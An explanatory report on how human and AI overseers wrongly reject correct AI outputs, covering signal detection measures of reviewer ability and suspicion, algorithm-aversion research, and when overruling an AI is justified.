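# When overseers wrongly reject correct AI outputs, and what that costs

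## What a false rejection is and how it is measured

Many organisations check an AI system's outputs before using them. For example, a doctor reads a suggested diagnosis, a programmer reads generated code, or one model audits another model's work. The person or model doing the checking is the overseer (or reviewer). An overseer makes a false rejection when it rejects a correct output, and a false acceptance when it accepts a wrong one.

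A clear case involves an older kind of automation, the collision-avoidance system TCAS, which works independently of air traffic control and gives complementary orders to the crews of two converging aircraft. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner bound for Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo jet, both carrying TCAS, were flying at the same height on crossing paths near Überlingen, in southern Germany. According to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German account, the controller in Zurich began telling the Tupolev's crew to descend at 21:34:49, and they did. Seven seconds after the controller began speaking, TCAS announced "climb, climb" in the Tupolev and "descend, descend" in the Boeing. The Boeing's captain obeyed. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official duty on that flight pointed out the climb order, but the pilot in command answered that the controller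 was guiding them down, and the crew kept descending. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the climb order, killing all 71 people aboard. Specialists at Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, later simulated the encounter and found that the aircraft would have stayed safely apart if both crews had accurately followed the first TCAS orders. The Tupolev's pilots had some excuse, because their manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order but also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions.

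The climb order was correct and the crew overruled it, so this was a false rejection, however understandable. The term describes an output and a decision without assigning blame. It applies whatever the motive, unlike algorithm aversion, which is the habit of discounting advice because it comes from a machine. The BFU assumed that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first.

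### Four outcomes and their many names

An output is correct or wrong, and the overseer accepts or rejects it. Each of the four combinations has collected several names.

| | Overseer rejects | Overseer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is wrong** | Hit (correct detection, correct self-reliance) | False acceptance (miss, over-reliance, misuse, incorrect AI reliance) |
| **Output is correct** | False rejection (false alarm, under-reliance, disuse, detrimental overriding, incorrect or detrimental self-reliance) | Correct acceptance (correct AI reliance; in signal detection theory, "correct rejection") |

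The terms "hit", "miss" and "false alarm" come from signal detection theory, a framework from the 1950s for studying how people pick out a stimulus from background noise (EBSCO, *Signal detection theory*). Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed applying it to overseers, with an error in the AI's output as the stimulus. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also treats monitoring as a signal detection task. The theory's term "correct rejection" can be confusing in oversight, because it means rightly reporting that there was no stimulus, and so refers to a good output that the reviewer *accepted*.

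The reliance terms come from research on how people use machines. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) credits Parasuraman and Riley (1997) with the terms "disuse" and "misuse". Most researchers now write "under-reliance" and "over-reliance", and they pay more attention to over-reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 13 measured over-reliance and 8 measured under-reliance.

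Researchers also disagree about what to count. In the scheme that Raees and Papangelis call traditional, any wrong final answer after correct advice is under-reliance. The "appropriateness" scheme also uses the answer people give before they see the AI's advice. Its central measure is relative AI reliance (RAIR), the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the person switched to the advice. This scheme leaves out people who start with the right answer, receive correct advice and then switch to a wrong answer. A rarer "dominance" scheme counts this as "detrimental under-reliance".

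The choice of denominator can change the reported rate severalfold, so comparing rates across papers requires checking it first. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of all cases, the AI was right and the person had begun with the opposite answer. People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of these disagreements and rejected it in the other 66%. As a share of all correct advice, including cases where the person already agreed, the false-rejection rate is about 18% (0.66 × 21 ÷ 77), assuming that nobody who agreed at first switched to a wrong answer.

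Some measures do not distinguish between correct outputs that people read and rejected and correct outputs that they ignored. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports an experiment in which raters judged whether sentences were factually accurate, with help from an AI assistant. It treats raters' errors on items that the assistant had judged correctly as evidence of under-reliance. Even with the best form of help, raters got only 86% of those items right. With two weaker forms, they did no better than without help and may have ignored the assistant.

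*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) instead uses a comparative test, under which a person under-relies when they fail to use advice that is better than the answer they would have reached alone. The two tests give the same result when a doctor rejects an accurate diagnosis and substitutes a wrong one, but they can differ for a sales forecast. If the AI's forecast is 5% off and the manager's own is 20% off, a manager who discards the AI's forecast has under-relied on it by the comparative test, even though the forecast was not exactly correct.

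How often people follow an AI does not show how often they wrongly reject its correct outputs. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. Their final accuracy is 100% if they override it only when it is wrong, but 33.3% if they override it only when it is right.

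### Ability and suspicion

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 950 are correct and 50 are wrong. A reviewer rejects 40 of the wrong ones and 95 of the correct ones. The detection rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects, which here is 40/50, or 0.80. The false-rejection rate, F, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects, which here is 95/950, or 0.10.

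Of the reviewer's 135 rejections, 95, or 70%, were of correct outputs, even though the reviewer looks decent by H and F. Unlike F, which measures only how the reviewer treats correct outputs, this 70% also depends on how many outputs were wrong. If half of the 1,000 outputs had been wrong, a reviewer with the same H and F would have rejected 400 wrong outputs and 50 correct ones, and only 11% of the rejections would have been mistakes.

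Signal detection theory turns H and F into two other numbers, one for ability and one for readiness to reject. It supposes that every output leaves the reviewer with an impression of wrongness, weak or strong. The impressions from correct outputs form a bell curve. Those from wrong outputs form another bell curve of the same width, further up the scale, and the two overlap. The reviewer draws a line somewhere and rejects everything above it. The formulas are:

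- sensitivity: d' = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has a proportion p of the area under the curve below it. Half the area lies below the mean, so z(0.50) is 0. In the example, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.10) is about −1.28, so d' is 0.84 + 1.28, or 2.12, and c is −(0.84 − 1.28)/2, or +0.22.

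Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. A reviewer who rejects at random has a d' of 0. The criterion, c, is the position of the line relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means that the reviewer needs more evidence of error to reject an output than a neutral judge would, and a negative c means that the reviewer needs less. In the example, the line lies 1.28 above the peak for correct outputs and the midpoint lies 1.06 above it, so c is 0.22. This reviewer leans slightly towards acceptance, but most of the rejections are still mistakes because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1.

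Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the same set-up for models that audit other models. The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. Chen and colleagues use the usual log-linear correction, which adds half a case to each count and one case to each total before dividing. It is harder to correct for curves that are not equally wide. If the true curves differ in width, d' can change even when only the line has moved.

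The reason to bother with any of this is that accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, mixes ability with suspicion. The example reviewer gets 895 of 1,000 decisions right. Suppose the next audit of 1,000 similar outputs gives only 805. At least two quite different changes could lie behind the drop:

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs rejected (of 50) | Correct outputs rejected (of 950) | Accuracy | d' | c |
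|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 | 95 | 89.5% | 2.12 | +0.22 |
| More suspicious | 45 | 190 | 80.5% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Less able | 34 | 179 | 80.5% | 1.35 | +0.21 |

The more suspicious reviewer can still tell good work from bad as well as before, but now rejects on weaker signs. The less able reviewer has become worse at telling them apart, while their threshold for rejecting has hardly changed. The first may need guidance on standards, while the second needs training or better evidence. Both have an accuracy of 80.5%, so a manager who sees only that figure cannot tell which problem a reviewer has. Accepting all 1,000 outputs unread would give an accuracy of 95%, higher than that of any reviewer in the table.

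This also happens with real people. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 participants to judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, either alone or with one of four kinds of AI support. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. The criterion did. Compared with people working alone, it was 0.19 lower among those who saw a plain AI recommendation and 0.34 lower among those who also saw an explanation. (A lack of significant difference in accuracy is weaker than proof of equal accuracy, but accuracy scores alone would have given no hint of the shift.)

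The meaning of a criterion depends on what the paper counts as a hit. In Benk and Miller's experiment, a hit is correctly reporting that the theme is there, so the lower c means that people needed less evidence to report it, not that they were more ready to reject the AI. Some papers on AI advice count accepting correct advice as the hit. On that convention, the example reviewer has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20. Sensitivity is still 2.12, but the criterion is −0.22 instead of +0.22 for identical behaviour. Berger and colleagues also focus on acceptance, modelling people's propensity to rely on advice.

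### When "correct" is hard to settle

So far somebody has always known which outputs were correct. In practice that can take some deciding.

An answer and its explanation can be wrong independently of each other, and Raees and Papangelis describe work that extends reliance measures to incorrect explanations. For example, a tax assistant might compute the right amount but cite a repealed law. Whether rejecting its work is a false rejection depends on what the reviewer was reviewing. If the client receives only the figure, the rejection is false, though forgivable, since a bad citation is a reasonable sign of careless work. If the whole memo goes into the file, the memo is the output, and rejecting it is correct because it contains an error. The organisation has to decide what counts as the output before it starts counting false rejections. Chen and colleagues take similar care with rejections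 of wrong outputs, recording a "right-reason hit" only when the reviewer names the requirement that the output violated, because a reviewer who rejects bad work over an imaginary flaw has not found the real error.

A program may run perfectly but use a software library that the reviewer objects to. Rejecting it is a hit if the assignment prohibited the library, and a false rejection if the reviewer merely dislikes it. A harder case is when the library breaks a written company rule that nobody gave to the AI system. That rejection also seems to be a hit, because the reviewer did the job properly and the fault lies with whoever wrote the instructions.

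Fairness is harder, since the parties may not share a rule. Langer and colleagues point out that researchers must choose a standard of fairness before they can measure how well people detect unfair outputs. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a hypothetical company that sells software for choosing job candidates and sets its own minimum selection rates for minority groups. It raises the question of whether the reviewer at the firm using the software is bound by the seller's idea of fairness. Until that question is settled, the same override can be a hit by the employer's standard and a false rejection by the seller's.

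Reviewers often edit outputs instead of rejecting them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* includes modifying an output among the ways of intervening, alongside stopping and overriding. The simplest way to classify an edit is by its effect. Changing a correct output into a wrong one is a false rejection, because the correct answer is lost. Rewording a correct output and leaving it correct is an acceptance that took some time. Repairing a wrong output is a hit. If a reviewer notices an error but replaces it with a different one, the detection succeeded but the result is still wrong, so it is better to record the detection and the final answer separately. Research offers little guidance on classifying edits. Raees and Papangelis found that studies have mostly used tasks with fixed answers and a plain choice to accept or reject, and have rarely examined people's ability to change what the AI gives them.

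Finally, the reference answer may itself be wrong, and even a few errors can badly distort the results. If the answer key for the 1,000 outputs mislabels 2% of them at random, 19 correct outputs are labelled "wrong" and 1 wrong output is labelled "correct". The reviewer behaves as before, and measured F barely changes, at 0.10. But measured H drops from 0.80 to 0.60, because 19 of the 68 outputs labelled "wrong" are correct and the reviewer rightly accepts most of them. Sensitivity appears to be 1.54 instead of 2.12, and the criterion rises to +0.51, so the errors in the key make a good reviewer look both less able and too lenient.

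Errors in the key can also inflate the false-rejection rate, mainly for careful reviewers. Suppose a reviewer rejects 40 of the 50 wrong outputs and only 10 of the 950 correct ones, but the key labels 10 of the wrong outputs "correct". If 8 of those 10 are among the 40 the reviewer rejected, the audit will count 18 false rejections, even though 8 of them were wrong outputs that the reviewer was right to reject.

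Chen and colleagues avoid the difficulty by building their test items. Each recommendation either meets every stated requirement or breaks exactly one, and the evidence of the breach is always in view. This gives a reliable answer key but covers only one simple kind of error. For ordinary work, independent experts can instead re-examine a sample of outputs without seeing the reviewer's decisions. The sample has to include accepted outputs as well as rejected ones, because experts who re-examine only the rejections can show that some apparent false rejections were justified, but will miss the wrong outputs that the reviewer and the key both accepted.

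## Algorithm aversion and what it is not

Algorithm aversion, or distrust of an output because a machine produced it, is a common explanation for why overseers reject correct outputs, but it is only sometimes the reason. People also reject correct outputs because they discount everybody's advice, overrate their own skill, think a machine should not be making the decision at all, or have good reason to doubt the system given its record. These causes call for different remedies. Accuracy statistics, for example, are unlikely to persuade a reviewer who objects on principle.

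### Formulas against experts

The idea of algorithm aversion grew out of an older dispute about whether experts or formulas make better predictions. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of studies that had compared the two. In the clinical method, an expert judges the facts of a case, while the statistical method combines them in a fixed way, using a formula or table.

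In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) describe the earliest comparison they knew of, a 1928 study of 3,000 offenders on parole in Illinois. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as his age and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also judged how the men would do. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

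By 1954, about 20 studies had compared experts' predictions with a formula's. The formula did at least as well in every one, once a statistical error in one study was found. Grove and Meehl also describe a later analysis of 136 studies, which counted a win only if the gap was about as large as the gap between 50% and 60% accuracy. The formula won 64 times, the experts 8 times, and the other 64 were roughly ties. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less, so the ties do little to support expert judgement. Most professionals still went on predicting by judgement.

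Because these results are averages, they show that an expert who always overrides the formula will usually do no better, and often worse, but not that any particular override was wrong. Each formula also did one narrow task with known inputs, so the results may not apply to, say, a chatbot that drafts legal memos.

### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, named the resistance and tested one possible cause. In their first experiment, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They read facts about real past students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each student's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model also predicted the ranks from the same facts.

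The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were, another saw the results of 15 forecasts by the model, a third did both, and the last had no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. They made one choice for all ten forecasts, before seeing any of them.

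The model was clearly more accurate than the participants. Its forecasts correlated at 0.53 with the students' real results, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts. In another task, ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

People who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Across the five experiments, 741 participants watched both forecasters, and 83% of them saw the model beat the human. Even those who saw the model win chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, and this difference was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison. Watching the human make larger errors did not significantly reduce the number who chose the human.

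People's estimates suggest that experience made their opinion of the model more realistic, though still too generous, rather than irrationally harsh. In the first experiment, people without practice expected the model to land within 5 percentiles of the truth 47% of the time, while those who had watched only the model expected 28%. The average payout implies that the true figure was about 18%.

Participants judged their own forecasts at least as generously as the model's. Their forecasts fell within range about 14% of the time, but those who had watched both the model and the human forecast estimated their own success rate at 32%. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, which cost them about 40 cents on average in the first experiment.

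Participants in this experiment chose a forecaster in advance, whereas a typical overseer sees each output before deciding on it, so the experiment does not measure a false-rejection rate. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that some people refused the model without having seen it err, so seeing errors cannot fully explain the refusals. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

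### Rival definitions

Researchers soon used the term for more than that finding. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, tabulated 24 published definitions. Some writers mean a reluctance to use algorithms that are imperfect but better than people. Others mean a loss of trust after seeing an algorithm err, or a tendency to discount a computer's advice more heavily than identical advice from a person. Still others mean almost any distrust of algorithms, however well the algorithm performs. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, pointed out that researchers often cite the 2015 experiments as evidence about how much people use algorithms in general, which those experiments did not test.

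Filiz and colleagues strictly define aversion as refusing an algorithm only when people clearly know that doing so lowers their expected gain. In their experiment, students at a German university imagined running a business that could use either an algorithm with a 70% chance of success or human experts with a 60% chance. Each participant received €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the experts cost 40 cents in expected pay. The odds were the same for everyone, but the service could be driving passengers, reading medical scans, assessing criminal case files, matching couples, choosing recipes or forecasting the weather. People chose the human experts more often when the possible consequences were more serious.

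The strict definition works well in a laboratory, where the experimenter can tell participants how accurate the algorithm is. It would exclude most real oversight, because reviewers rarely know the system's exact accuracy. In this report, algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's output less weight than its accuracy warrants, or less than the same output would get from a person.

Those two tests can give different answers. Suppose an AI system and a colleague are equally reliable, and a reviewer gives too little weight to both. The reviewer underweights the AI by the accuracy test but treats it no worse than the colleague. Only a comparison with a person can show that the reviewer discounts the AI because it is a machine, so a study without one leaves other explanations open.

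### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg and colleagues ran that kind of comparison in six experiments and found the reverse of aversion. Lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The researchers measured this by the weight of advice:

- weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

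If someone first guesses 100, receives advice of 200 and settles on 130, the weight is 30/100, or 0.30. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

This conflicts less with the work of Dietvorst and colleagues than it seems to. In their first experiment, people without practice were more confident in the model than in themselves (3.04 versus 2.70 on a five-point scale). The gap was wider in their largest experiment (3.75 versus 2.92). People may well favour an algorithm at first and lose confidence in it once they see its mistakes.

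The kind of task probably matters too. Participants in the forecasting experiments thought that the model was better at weighing information consistently and avoiding obvious mistakes, but that people were better at learning from errors and, in the admissions task, at spotting underrated candidates. An algorithm should therefore meet more resistance in work that seems to depend on such insight, even if it does that work well. The results of Filiz and colleagues suggest that the gravity of the decision also matters. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier evidence that the preference for algorithms fades among people who know the subject well.

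### Four look-alikes

People tend to give too little weight to anyone's advice. Logg and colleagues found this even in the experiments where participants favoured algorithms. If an adviser is as accurate as you are and your errors are unrelated, the best estimate is usually the average of your two estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.50. Someone who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.30 and an equally accurate person's advice 0.20 prefers the algorithm but underuses both. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people switched to correct AI advice at a low rate. This looks like aversion, but we can't tell from that rate alone whether the same people would have listened to a person.

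**Overconfidence.** A reviewer may think highly of the AI but even more highly of themselves. In one experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues made the target easier for some participants by paying them for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth. These participants were more confident in their own forecasts than the others were (3.20 against 2.67), but about equally confident in the model. Their greater confidence in themselves is therefore the likelier reason that they chose the model less often. People also seemed more willing to choose the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own, though this compares results from two separate experiments.

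This problem affects a recent military study. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers classed following wrong AI advice as automation bias and rejecting correct AI advice as algorithm aversion. In the easier rounds, automation bias occurred in 3.9% of trials among cadets and 9.0% among the public. Algorithm aversion was far more common, at 44.4% among cadets and 45.1% among the public.

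Those last two figures are weak evidence of aversion. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. The paper also describes an analysis of rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the analysis appears to include rounds in which the two already matched. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and about 44% of all rounds carried AI advice, so roughly 519 of the cadets' easier rounds would have carried it. The analysis contains 516 trials. For the public, the same calculation gives about 1,580, and the analysis contains 1,592. If those matching rounds were included, a cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept the answer would count as averse, because the researchers defined following advice as switching to it.

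The size of the result also suggests that 44.4% is not a share of all trials. The researchers randomised whether the advice was correct, so about half the trials should have contained correct advice. If cadets had rejected correct advice in 44.4% of all trials, they would have rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. That is hard to believe, because they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice and so must have agreed with most of the correct advice from the start.

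Cadets changed their answer in 6.5% of cases after advice from an AI and 6.1% after advice from a human analyst. For the public, the figures were 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so a dislike of machines does not seem to explain why these people stuck to their first answers.

Some people have a moral objection to letting a machine decide, even when they accept that it is more accurate. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) reports that Greek teachers worried about a computer's inability to allow for a pupil's learning difficulties or family troubles. That worry is partly about accuracy, since a mark that ignores relevant facts may be wrong, but it may also reflect a belief that pupils deserve to have a person consider their case. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the reviewer would still object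 if the machine never made a mistake.

Filiz and colleagues count every choice of the human experts as aversion, even when the task is to assess criminal files. Their participants may have felt that only people should assess evidence of guilt, and the graver scenarios are the most likely to raise such feelings. The experiment does not show how much of the extra resistance came from this. Acting on the objection would reduce accuracy, however, and would mostly harm other people. With the stated odds, the algorithm would read the scans of 70 out of 100 patients successfully, and the doctors would read 60. An organisation may accept some loss of accuracy to have a human decide, but a reviewer who rejects a correct output for moral reasons is still making a false rejection.

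Rejecting an unreliable system's outputs can be sensible even when some of them are correct. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and is right 60% of the time, while the reviewer is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases they will disagree in 44, and the AI will be right in only 12 of those. With no further evidence about the individual cases, the reviewer's best policy is to overrule the AI every time, because this produces 12 errors in those 44 cases, while deferring to the AI would produce 32. The reviewer will then wrongly reject 12 of the AI's 60 correct answers, a false-rejection rate of 20%, without any algorithm aversion.

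The participants in the forecasting experiments had less excuse for rejecting the model. Their doubts about it were reasonable, but most of those who saw both the model's forecasts and their own had seen that theirs were worse. A system's record should be compared with the record of whatever will replace its output.

### Saying one thing and doing another

Surveys often measure aversion by asking people what they think of AI. Two experiments with professionals suggest that these opinions often do not predict decisions, so such surveys may be an unreliable way to find reviewers likely to reject correct outputs.

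Gaube and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis. Six of the eight suggestions were accurate. Human experts had written all of them, but the researchers told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The radiologists rated the advice significantly worse when it carried the AI label. The other doctors' ratings did not differ significantly between the two labels.

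However, the radiologists did not appear to follow advice any less when it was labelled as coming from AI. The label had no significant effect on their diagnostic accuracy, whether the advice was right or wrong. If it had made them reject correct advice more often, their accuracy on those cases should have fallen, though a small effect could have gone undetected and accuracy is only an indirect measure of following advice. Too much agreement was the larger danger, since about 28% of the radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received bad advice. Unlike the cadets, the doctors saw the advice before making their own diagnosis, so they had no first answer to defend.

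The harder case is *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), which tested the Greek teachers. According to Dolan, more than 1,300 of them reviewed a piece of student work in their own subject, with a checklist showing which parts were correct. Every piece came with an incorrect mark of 5 out of 10, said to come from either an AI or a colleague. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, so the mark was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved a 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers then measured how far each teacher's final mark was from the correct one.

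The teachers said the AI was less competent, less fair and less accountable than a colleague, and most did not want to use it. Yet when the initial mark was too harsh, their final marks were 22% further from the correct mark if they believed an AI had given the initial one. When the initial mark was too lenient, its supposed source made no significant difference.

This apparent contradiction may arise because the teachers' opinion of the AI depended on the mark they saw. Those who saw a harsh mark credited the algorithm with more ability and responsibility, apparently because they took severity as a sign of rigour. Goulas and colleagues estimate that this higher opinion explains over half of the effect. That explanation is less certain than the main result, because the experimenters randomised the label and the direction of the error but not the teachers' opinions.

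These teachers' behaviour therefore showed no aversion to AI compared with a person, and with harsh marks it showed the opposite. They might still have rejected correct marks from the AI. Every mark in the experiment was wrong, so it contains no false rejections and cannot directly measure how often teachers make them. It does show that an organisation could survey its reviewers, find widespread distrust of AI, and be mistaken about whether they err towards rejecting its outputs or accepting them.

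### Whether distrust makes better reviewers

Recruiting sceptics may also help. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves. Each worker checked ten, and the analysis used the last seven, of which four were wrong and three were correct. Among the 1,230 workers who had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, those who liked it less tended to catch more errors and be more accurate overall.

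The sceptics also rejected more of the correct figures. In this experiment that cost them little, because most of the figures were wrong. Beck and colleagues do not state the rates for each attitude group in their text, but invented ones show how much the mix matters:

| Reviewer | Detection rate (H) | False-rejection rate (F) | Accuracy when 4 of 7 outputs are wrong | Accuracy when 5% of outputs are wrong |
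|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 0.60 | 0.30 | 64.3% | 69.5% |
| Sceptical | 0.70 | 0.40 | 65.7% | 60.5% |

Both reviewers have a sensitivity of 0.78, but the sceptic rejects more readily, with a criterion of −0.14 against +0.14. Rejecting more readily helps slightly when most outputs are wrong and does serious harm when nearly all are right. Without a comparison of sensitivity, the sceptics' higher accuracy in the experiment does not show that they have better judgement. The researchers also did not assign people their attitudes, so something else about the sceptics could explain the difference.

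In the same experiment, the researchers made the first three figures either all correct or all wrong, and this had no meaningful effect on how people treated the next seven. The forecasting experiments suggest that early errors would lead to more rejections. But these workers received no feedback, so some may not have noticed the errors, and they could check every new figure against the table in front of them. Seeing an algorithm err may matter less when people can verify each output themselves.

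The other result concerns a table from the technology company BlackBerry. The figure presented as the AI's was correct, but to recognise this, workers had to know the difference between two methods of counting emissions from purchased electricity. 79% of them wrongly rejected the figure. Few people are that averse to algorithms, so most of the workers probably just did not know how the two methods differ.

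## How often correct outputs are overruled, and when overruling is justified

A reviewer who is more accurate than the AI can sensibly overrule it in every disagreement, as in the example of the AI that was right 60% of the time. When the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, the same reasoning favours deferring to the AI. For yes-or-no questions, a simple formula shows how strongly it does so.

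Suppose the AI is right in a proportion *a* of cases and the reviewer, working alone, in a proportion *h*, and that their errors are unrelated. The AI is right and the reviewer wrong in a(1 − h) of all cases, and the reverse happens in h(1 − a). The AI is therefore right in this share of their disagreements:

- a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

If the AI is right 90% of the time (a = 0.90) and the reviewer 80% (h = 0.80), they disagree in 26 of 100 cases. The AI is right in 18 of those (69%) and the reviewer in 8. Both are wrong in another 2 cases. A reviewer who always keeps their own answer makes 20 errors, while one who always defers makes 10. The reviewer who never defers also rejects 18 of the AI's 90 correct answers, a false-rejection rate of 20%.

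A reviewer who is right 80% of the time has good reason to trust their own judgement in general, so they can easily miss that they are right in only 31% of their disagreements with this AI. But a reviewer who always defers contributes nothing. To be useful, the reviewer has to catch some of the 8 cases where the AI is wrong without rejecting too many of the 18 where it is right, which takes evidence about the particular case.

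### When the calculation misleads

The calculation assumes that the two judges make errors independently, that each judge's accuracy is the same on every kind of case, and that someone knows both accuracies.

The errors of people and AI systems are usually not independent, because both tend to find the same cases hard. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured a correlation of 0.41 between the two sets of errors in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, where 0 would mean unrelated errors. With that correlation, the two judges in the example would disagree in only 16 cases out of 100, and the AI would be right in 13 of them, or 81%. Shared errors reduce both kinds of disagreement by the same number, so the cases where only the AI is right fall from 18 to 13, and those where only the person is right fall from 8 to 3. The gap stays at 10 because it is the difference between the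 two accuracies. The judge who is more accurate overall is therefore right in most disagreements, whatever the correlation.

Uneven difficulty matters more. Suppose 80% of cases are routine and the AI gets 97% of them right, but only 62% of the unusual ones. Its overall accuracy is still 90%. If the reviewer is right 80% of the time on both kinds, the AI is right in 89% of the disagreements over routine cases and only 29% of those over unusual ones. The reviewer should defer on routine cases and overrule on unusual ones, provided they can tell which is which.

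The accuracies are often uncertain. If the AI in the original example were right only 75% of the time in daily use, it would be right in 43% of disagreements, and the reviewer would do better to overrule it. The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* describes a study of 652 physicians that tested an AI model under realistic clinical conditions. The model beat less experienced clinicians but did not match expert dermatologists. When they disagree with the same system, a junior doctor might therefore do better to defer to it and a senior doctor to overrule it. People can also misjudge their own accuracy, as participants did in the admissions-forecasting experiment.

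### The broken leg

Meehl, the psychologist who compared experts with formulas, gave the standard justification for overruling. In his example, a formula predicts that a certain professor will probably go to the cinema tonight, but somebody knows that he has just broken his leg. That person should ignore the formula, even if it is usually accurate, because it doesn't account for the broken leg, which is enough to keep the professor at home.

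In the first example, the AI and the reviewer are both right in 72 cases and both wrong in 2, so the odds are 36 to 1 that an answer they agree on is right. A new fact justifies dropping that answer only if it is more than 36 times as likely to turn up when the answer is wrong as when it is right. A broken leg probably meets this threshold. If the two disagree, the odds in the AI's favour are only 18 to 8, so the threshold falls to 2.25 times.

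In both cases the fact has to be new. A doctor who has already considered a patient's age when making a diagnosis can't count it again as a reason to overrule the AI. Extra information also doesn't guarantee better judgement, as the comparisons Grove and Meehl reviewed showed.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found signs of a similar policy in an earlier experiment. People who questioned a chatbot in that experiment answered more accurately than either people or the chatbot alone, which the original researchers attributed to skilful cross-examination. But on factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the chatbot were less likely to answer correctly. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the chatbot when they didn't. The evidence is indirect, since people may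 have talked longer about harder questions. If this explanation is right, the advantage depends on people knowing answers that the model gets wrong, and it will shrink as models become more accurate.

### What people do when they disagree with an AI

Reviewers overrule AI systems far more often than this reasoning would support. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people adopted only 34% of the correct AI answers that contradicted their own. When the AI was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Disagreements with a correct AI made up 21% of all cases and disagreements with a wrong AI 13%, so the AI was right in about 62% of disagreements. Based on these rounded figures, people resolved only about 52% of disagreements correctly and would have done better by deferring to the AI every time.

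Among these disagreements, the detection rate was 0.80 and the false-rejection rate 0.66. That gives a sensitivity of about 0.43 and a criterion of about −0.63, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and strongly inclined to reject both. The cases were not simply too hard for them. Other people who judged the disputed cases without seeing the AI's answer agreed with it 71% of the time when it was right, a result on which Berger and colleagues build a review design called the hybrid confirmation tree. (They also agreed with it 53% of the time when it was wrong.)

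The 34% is partly an estimate. In four of the ten datasets, different people worked with and without the AI, so the researchers compared the two groups to infer how many people had changed their minds. If everyone in the unaided group already agreed with the AI on a case, the researchers counted adoption as zero, which probably understates how willing people were to change their minds.

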